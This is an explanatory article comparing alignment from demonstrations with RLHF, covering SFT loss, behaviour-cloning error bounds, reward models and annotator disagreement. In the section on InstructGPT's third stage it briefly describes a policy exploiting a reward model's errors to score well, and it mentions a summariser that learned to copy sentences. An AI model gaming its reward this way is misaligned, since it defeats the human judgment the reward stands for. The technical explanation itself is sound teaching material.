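# Alignment from Demonstrations and RLHF Compared by Data, Training Stages and Complexity

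## Demonstrations, comparisons and the three stages of RLHF

Aligning a large language model means training it to give answers that match what its users intend. Developers do much of this with two kinds of data. A demonstration gives the model a good answer to imitate. A comparison gives two answers to the same prompt and records which one a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both in three stages. It first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, then trains a reward model on comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and finally uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Alignment from demonstrations (AfD) is an attempt to get similar results without comparisons.

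### What a pretrained model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of single steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

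Here $y_{<j}$ stands for the answer's tokens before the *j*-th. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make real text more probable, and it takes an enormous amount of text. Meta, for example, pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

This objective does not train a model to answer requests. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that if GPT-3, the company's large model at the time, was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with more requests of the same kind, such as explaining climate change or the big bang. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on a web page could easily be one item in a list, but it doesn't help the person who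 asked. InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, replied with a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), includes real outputs that fail in the same way. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts in French. When asked what a particular list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make a point, and they note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. This means GPT-3 had at least part of the ability but used it unreliably.

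OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" capabilities the model already has, and notes that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If that description is right, it strengthens the case for demonstrations, because drawing out an existing ability should take less teaching than creating one.

### One prompt, two kinds of data

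In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, so the formula above describes a policy. "Policy" and "language model" can therefore mean the same thing below.

Take the prompt "Explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old." A demonstration pairs it with one answer, here an invented one:

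> Three astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked around on it, picked up some rocks and came home.

The author of a demonstration is usually a person, though Zeng and colleagues note that it can also be a larger, already aligned model such as GPT-4. A comparison needs a second answer to the same prompt:

> Apollo 11 left Earth on a Saturn V on 16 July 1969 and entered lunar orbit three days later.

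The second answer is accurate but unsuitable for a six-year-old. An annotator who prefers the answer about the astronauts and their rocks produces a comparison, usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. In RLHF, both answers normally come from a model, often the one in training, and the annotator only chooses between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find choosing much easier than writing an ideal answer.

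A demonstration contains a complete good answer but doesn't indicate what makes it good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) treats this as a basic flaw of training by imitation, because the objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. In the example, "huge rocket" and "four of them walked around on it" both depart from the text, but only the second misinforms a child. A comparison can target that difference, but it yields very little information per judgment, and because it is purely relative, the winning answer may still be bad.

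One more definition recurs at every stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose human writers tell the Moon landing as an adventure half the time and as a list of facts the other half, while a model produces the adventure 90% of the time and the list 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence from writers to model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{writers} \,\|\, \text{model})$, is about 0.51, and the divergence from model to writers is about 0.37. If the model never produces the list, the divergence from writers to model becomes infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something the writers do. The divergence from model to writers rises only to about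 0.69.

Minimising the divergence with the writers first pushes the model to cover everything the writers do, while putting the model first can produce a model that does only one of those things. Fine-tuning on demonstrations puts the writers first. The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage puts the model first and compares it with an earlier copy of itself. Papers differ on which direction they call "forward". *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the word when the writers come first, and Zeng and colleagues use it when the model does.

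### The three stages in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and took most of their prompts from customers trying out OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API).

| Stage | What goes in | Who produces it | Network in training | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 13,000 prompts, each with a demonstration | Contractors write the answers and most of the prompts; customers write the other prompts | GPT-3 | The SFT model, which imitates the contractors |
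| 2. Reward modelling | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 answers in order of preference | Customers write most of the prompts, models write the answers, contractors rank them | An SFT model with a single score as its output | The reward model |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts with no human label | Customers write the prompts, the policy writes the answers, the reward model scores them | The SFT model | InstructGPT |

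Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts in the first stage. The researchers built many of those by taking one instruction and varying the worked examples that came with it, so the number of separately invented tasks must be well below 13,000. In the second stage, the prompt count understates the amount of data, because ranking *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, though these overlap heavily because each answer appears in several pairs.

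The third stage trains the policy without human judges. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to score higher. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model. This is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgment, and a policy that strays far enough will find answers that exploit its errors to score well. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the second and third stages. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from SFT models, and only some involved answers from models already trained with PPO.

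People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3 because it handled them badly. OpenAI therefore had contractors write the first instructions, trained a model on demonstrations alone, and released it to customers in early 2021. That model worked well enough to attract users, and their prompts became the customer prompts in all three datasets used to train its successor with RLHF.

### From robots and Atari to text

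Learning from demonstrations is the older idea. Researchers in robotics, autonomous driving and game playing had long trained policies on recordings of experts. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a policy learns to take the action the expert took. Sun and van der Schaar point out that SFT is behaviour cloning applied to tokens. A more ambitious version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the expert's behaviour to infer the reward the expert appears to be pursuing, then trains a policy on that reward.

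Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from these choices while the policy trained to maximise it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The same method also trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score.

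A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two kinds of data in the now familiar order, with imitation first and a learned reward afterwards. The combination beat pure imitation in at least seven of nine games. Comparisons alone did badly in games that are hard to explore. They produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an annotator has no basis for a preference when the agent never does anything interesting. Most of the annotators were programs that read the true game score, so the experiment is better evidence about how the two signals work together than about how people judge. Still, it is an early argument for including a demonstration stage even when comparisons are plentiful.

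Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 without first training it on human-written demonstrations of the task. With 5,000 judgments, each a choice of the best of four continuations, the model learned to continue stories in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where a model trained on 60,000 judgments mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some annotators used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

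Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation the following year with closer supervision of the annotators, and this time they started from a model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons was preferred to those human summaries in 61% of judgments, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only to imitate them. Some of the difference is due to length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods. The rest of the gap suggests that mediocre examples limit how well a model can perform by imitation.

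### Two senses of alignment from demonstrations

RLHF is no longer the only training done after pretraining. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one component alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both lists include SFT, but developers have evidently been willing to replace the later stages.

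That makes it reasonable to ask what reward modelling and reinforcement learning add to SFT, what they require, and whether demonstrations could supply the same benefit. They improved on SFT for InstructGPT, at least, where Ouyang and colleagues' annotators preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 and the models trained with PPO to the SFT model. The often-quoted finding that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 doesn't isolate this improvement, because it compares a model trained with all three stages to one trained with none.

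In the narrow sense, "alignment from demonstrations" means SFT alone. Sun and van der Schaar introduced the term in a wider sense, in which the developer also infers a reward from the demonstrations, as in IRL, and uses it to select the model's answers or train the model. They object that almost everyone had used demonstrations only for SFT. They argue that comparisons are noisy, since the same model writes both answers and the difference can be slight, and that continual annotation is expensive. Some data, such as medical records, can't go to outside annotators, but a hospital already has its doctors' decisions to use as demonstrations. They also write that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise, which seems too strong given what happened with the Reddit summaries.

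The wide sense has some recent support. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 demonstrations, and a judge model preferred it to the original in 79% of decided cases. Further training against a reward inferred from the same demonstrations raised that to 86%. They collected no comparisons. But GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and the inferred reward relies partly on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another aligned model, Google's Gemma 3. The small model probably got some of the benefit of other people's comparisons through those two models.

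## Stage one: fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss function as pretraining, so the choices specific to this stage are mostly about the data: which prompts to use, who answers them, and how long to train on the answers.

### From prompts to training sequences

Developers first need prompts that resemble what users will ask. A comparison in the InstructGPT paper suggests that this resemblance matters more than the number of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations from contractors. Public collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about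 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

People then write the answers. At OpenAI, about 40 contractors did this after passing a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and answered delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and graded the written answers from 1 to 7, looking for about a 6. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. The demonstrations therefore reflect somewhat different priorities from those the contractors later applied as judges.

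Software then joins each prompt and answer into one sequence, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends, where the assistant's begins and where the answer stops. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so that the model learns to respond to users' questions but not to write them. Lambert calls this prompt masking. In a conversation with several turns, developers count either every assistant answer or only the last one.

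### The loss for a three-token answer

For one demonstration $(x, y)$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Because that probability is a product over tokens, the loss is a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose the prompt is "What did the astronauts bring home?", the demonstrated answer is "Some Moon rocks", and each word is one token. (A real answer would have one more token, the marker that ends it.)

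| Token | Probability given the text before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Moon | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| rocks | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Whole answer | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 2.30 |

"Moon" accounts for more than half of the loss because it was the token the model least expected. Training then changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The network gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. At position *j*, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

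$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j}) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_j]$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. An update therefore pushes the score for "Moon" up with a strength of 0.75, the score for "rocks" up with a strength of only 0.2, and the score of every alternative down in proportion to its current probability.

The software averages these slopes over a batch of demonstrations, takes a small step and repeats. The steps are smaller than in pretraining because the aim is to adjust a capable model without damaging it. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model trained with a peak learning rate (which controls step size) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

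### Choosing when to stop

Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching the loss on demonstrations held back from training. When it starts to rise, the model is probably memorising its training data. For InstructGPT this happened after one epoch, or one pass through the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 epochs, because both the contractors' ratings and the reward model's scores improved with further training.

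A plausible explanation is that the loss measures the probability of one particular wording. If further training makes "lunar" more likely, the probability of "Moon" might fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The loss on "Some Moon rocks" would then rise by 1.61, even though "Some lunar rocks" is just as good an answer.

Since the loss was a poor guide, Ouyang and colleagues picked the final SFT model by its reward model score. This complicates any comparison between demonstrations and RLHF, because they used a network trained on comparison data to select their "SFT only" baseline. A developer without comparison data would need another way to choose a model. Lambert describes teams that try several learning rates and keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that does best on held-out evaluations.

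Ouyang and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a separate model, not the 16-epoch baseline. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data, which they found helped the later PPO training.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for using few demonstrations. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa on 1,000 demonstrations and used no comparisons. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from a collection of public tasks. They took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and dropped any that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.

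Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same version of LLaMa on 52,000 machine-written examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. The result against DaVinci003 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two systems started from different pretrained models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of RLHF. The number 1,000 is also a little misleading, because LIMA's answers were long and its dataset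 was no smaller than InstructGPT's when measured by text. The average lengths in the LIMA paper imply a total of about 690,000 tokens. The same calculation for InstructGPT gives about 620,000 answer tokens, even including its validation set, since half of the answers to contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

The evidence on quality is more direct. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and again on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the filtered version half a point higher on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than the same number of how-to articles, though the two sources differ in other ways too. Adding more examples without adding variety improved the results little. As with InstructGPT, a standard measure of fit didn't help the researchers choose a checkpoint. Perplexity,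 the exponential of the average loss per token (about 2.15 for "Some Moon rocks"), didn't track answer quality, so they picked one by hand using 50 held-out prompts.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews several follow-up studies and concludes that much of the difference between a pretrained model and its aligned version comes from a small set of stylistic tokens. Its own results suggest that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. Lambert similarly says that small, focused datasets can work very well for chat, but not for harder skills such as mathematics and code.

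The datasets for those skills have grown a great deal. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, about 10,000 human-written examples could produce a state-of-the-art result. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* that Tülu 3's dataset had around 300 million tokens, and that the dataset for the open reasoning model Olmo 3 a year later had about 20 billion. Much of the recent growth comes from longer answers, which now include long chains of reasoning. Lambert considers a million prompts enough for an excellent starting point for later training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

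Models write the worked reasoning because people could hardly write 20 billion tokens of it. Lambert describes a procedure in which developers start with good prompts, often from people, ask a strong model to produce variations on them, and have the same or another strong model answer them all. This can easily multiply the data tenfold. Strong models answer most instructions well, but Lambert still sees a need for human data on tasks that are new to them, such as in healthcare and law.

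Machine-written demonstrations also make SFT less distinct from the later stages. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 first learned from more than 100,000 demonstrations written by an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT passed on some of the effect of that training.

### Can errors compound?

SFT is behaviour cloning in which the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is the writer. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the model is trained to predict each token from the writer's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it produces "Some Mars", it must continue from an opening that no demonstration contains, and it may well make further mistakes.

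A simple calculation shows how bad this could get. Suppose the model makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token while it is still on the writer's track, and that after the first error the rest of the answer is worthless. An error at token *h* of an *H*-token answer spoils $H - h + 1$ tokens, so the expected number of spoiled tokens is at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H - h + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

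With one error per 10,000 tokens, the bound is about half a token for an answer of 100 tokens and about 50 for an answer of 1,000. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that growth with the square of the length is unavoidable in the worst case if only the per-step error is known. This growth depends on scoring each token separately. If the whole answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, as it normally does in RLHF, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most $\varepsilon H$, which is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.1 for the long one.

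Robotics researchers responded with interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches. Applying this to text would require a contractor to correct the model's unfinished answers token by token, which is hardly practical.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the older analysis is too pessimistic about ordinary behaviour cloning. They measure error over the whole answer instead of averaging it per token. If the expert always gives the same answer to a given prompt and total scores range from 0 to *R*, the expected loss is at most $R\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the model departs from the expert's answer anywhere. The model and the expert produce identical text until the first departure, so the demonstrations cover every state needed to determine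 $\rho$. If the model does depart, it can lose at most *R*.

The logarithmic loss that SFT uses turns out to control this whole-answer error. For *n* demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that the network could represent, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J(\pi^\star)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected total scores of the expert and the trained model. The length *H* doesn't appear. If every token earns its own credit, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. Length could still enter through $\Pi$, but it need not when the network uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do.

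The result depends on training bringing the loss, summed over the whole answer, close to its lowest possible value. Any shortfall $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ adds a term proportional to $R\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ to the bound. This condition is demanding for long answers, because a total shortfall of 0.1 allows 0.001 per token over 100 tokens but only 0.0001 over 1,000. If the shortfall per token stays the same as answers get longer, the bound again depends on length. The two analyses are therefore compatible, and the practical question is whether training becomes more accurate per token as answers grow.

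The theorem also requires that the network can represent the expert. When it can't, ordinary next-token training produces answers that get worse with length, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). A given model may well be unable to represent human writers. Human writers also vary, and Foster and colleagues obtain a slower rate for an expert who doesn't always give the same answer. In the worst case, halving the gap then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. This rate still doesn't depend on length if the whole answer gets one score.

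Their experiments give the theory partial support. When episodes were lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's shortfall hardly changed in a simulated walking task and shrank slightly in an Atari game. The shortfall did grow with length in the one language task, where a small transformer completed strings of nested brackets and earned a point for each valid string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, and note that the expert network's weights, which they use as a rough measure of its complexity, also grew with length. That explanation is reasonable, but developers who need long, difficult answers may still face a growing shortfall.

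In all these experiments, the clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly. Demonstrations from a similar model come closer to meeting this condition than demonstrations from people do. That might be one reason machine-written data works so well, though the experiments didn't test this.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A model that perfectly imitates an expert, whether a person or another model, performs only as well as that expert. Foster and colleagues measure how far the model's score falls below the expert's and don't assume that the expert is optimal, so their guarantee doesn't show that a model can outperform the expert.

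The update rule also helps explain Stiennon and colleagues' objection that imitation doesn't separate serious errors from harmless ones. If the model gives "Moon" a probability of 0.25 after "Some", "lunar" 0.25 and "Mars" 0.05, the demonstration "Some Moon rocks" lowers the score of "lunar" five times as much as that of "Mars", because the size of each reduction depends only on how probable the alternative already is. Other demonstrations may use "lunar" and raise its score again, and few will contain "Mars", so a large dataset should correct this for common phrases. But the model then learns how often writers choose each word, which is only indirect evidence of how good the word is. A demonstration never identifies a bad answer or shows how much worse one alternative is than another.

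This may matter for refusals. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations included 13 that partly or wholly declined a harmful request and explained why. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. More refusals would presumably have helped, but each would have shown the model one acceptable response and no unacceptable ones.

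## Stage two: training a reward model on comparisons

Unlike demonstrations, the data for the second stage of RLHF includes answers that somebody judged to be worse. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgments and can then use it to score far more answers than people could read.

### Where the answers come from

The stage begins with several answers to one prompt, sampled from the current model. The answers usually differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

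The quality of these answers depends on stage one. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 might respond to the request about the Moon landing with four lists of unrelated requests. An annotator could rank the lists, but would only be picking the best of four useless answers. The Atari agents had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge because they never did anything worth preferring.

Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair of wrong answers. But the reward model will later have to score answers from a policy that starts out as the SFT model, and comparisons between irrelevant lists are poor preparation for telling a good explanation from a slightly better one.

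The same reasoning applies after the first round. Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on-policy, here meaning on answers from the current family of models. Models differ in how they write, and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. Lambert cites research that favours such data over public collections of answers from many popular models, but also says the need for it is not well documented. A team can reuse good human demonstrations for its next model, while comparisons between an old model's answers become less relevant as the model changes.

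### From rankings to pairs

InstructGPT's contractors saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and recorded, for example, whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training.

The reward model learned only from the order of the answers, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. According to Lambert, this is common practice even when annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but then reduced each judgment to which answer was preferred.

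The 33,000 ranked prompts gave between 198,000 and 1.19 million pairs, but these totals overstate the information collected. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits, about as much as 18 or 19 independent either-or judgments could provide.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. Developers replace the last layer with one that computes a single score, $r(x, y)$, as a weighted sum of these numbers. They then train the whole network.

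Annotators never state a score, so training needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two scores, and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each answer's reward with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice depends on the difference in rewards as in the formula.

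The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer about the astronauts and their rocks and 0.4 to the answer about the Saturn V. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if the annotator does prefer the first answer, and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if the annotator prefers the second.

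The slope of the loss determines how strongly each comparison changes the two scores. If the annotator prefers the answer that the model gave a 0.69 probability of winning, the update raises that answer's score and lowers the other's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the annotator prefers the other answer, the directions reverse and the strength is 0.69. The update lowers only the rejected answer's score, whereas an SFT update lowers the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated token.

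### Batches, size and the zero point

Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, because an answer ranked among nine appears in eight pairs and so contributed to as many as eight separate updates. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging the loss over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prompt}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

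This also saves computation, because the network processes each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs instead of running at least once per pair. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs. The reward model still overfitted quickly when trained for more than one epoch, whereas the SFT model had kept improving over 16 epochs, as judged by the contractors.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Some larger reward models reached a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. That was a problem because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a second network that PPO needs to estimate how well an unfinished answer will eventually score. A 175-billion-parameter reward model and value function would also have greatly increased the compute PPO required.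 In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

Ouyang and colleagues started the 6-billion-parameter reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks, rather than from the SFT model, as the standard description of RLHF suggests they would. They did this mostly for historical reasons, and found that starting from GPT-3 itself or an SFT model worked about as well. Stage two therefore depends on stage one more for the quality of the answers being compared than for the reward model's starting parameters.

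The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training leaves the zero point arbitrary. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4, for example, give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore shifted all the scores by a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. The shift doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, but it gives the next stage, which scores answers one at a time, a known reference point.

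A positive score means only roughly that an answer is better than a typical demonstration. Comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt and nothing to those for another would leave the loss unchanged. Shifting every score by a single constant can't correct for such differences between prompts.

### How predictable annotators are

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. These rates are normal for the task. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 73% of the time when they compared summaries for the earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues.

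To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on the judgments of four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors in the held-out group and 72.4% of the choices of contractors they had been trained on, which is about as well as another contractor would have done.

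A reward model might still be able to exceed 72.6% accuracy. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of annotators would make the same choice. Two annotators picked at random would agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), but a model that always chose the popular answer would be right 84% of the time. Alternatively, annotators might be unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that. Because the agreement rate is about the same in both cases, the InstructGPT reward model may have been close to its limit or more than ten points below it.

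The small drop for unfamiliar contractors suggests that the reward model learned more than the habits of particular people. But OpenAI had selected everyone in the five groups through the same process. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the scores would predict a broader public's preferences.

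More data corrects for careless annotators but not for annotators who want different things. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the standard model assumes everyone shares a single preference mechanism. A common extension gives each annotator a reliability $\beta$ and predicts their choices with $\sigma(\beta(r_w - r_l))$. With the score difference of 0.8, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ prefers the first answer 83% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ only 60%. Both still lean towards the same answer, so as long as $\beta$ is positive, this extension can represent inattention but not a real difference in taste.

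### Consistent people with a cyclic average

Differences in taste can make it impossible for any score to fit. Imagine three annotators who rank a brief answer, a story and a detailed account of the Moon landing:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Story | Detailed |
| Ben | Story | Detailed | Brief |
| Chloe | Detailed | Brief | Story |

Each of them is consistent. But Ana and Chloe prefer the brief answer to the story, Ana and Ben prefer the story to the detailed account, and Ben and Chloe prefer the detailed account to the brief answer. No score can match all three of these two-to-one majorities, because it would have to put the brief answer above itself. This is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century.

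If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of annotators prefer one of the two answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that the outcome is worse when a pair is missing. If the data contain no comparison of the brief answer with the detailed account, the fit ranks the brief answer first, the story second and the detailed account last, with scores 0.69 apart at each step. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer the brief answer to the detailed account, when only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would put a different answer first. Full rankings, like those OpenAI collected, offer some protection because they cover every pair of answers to a prompt except ties.

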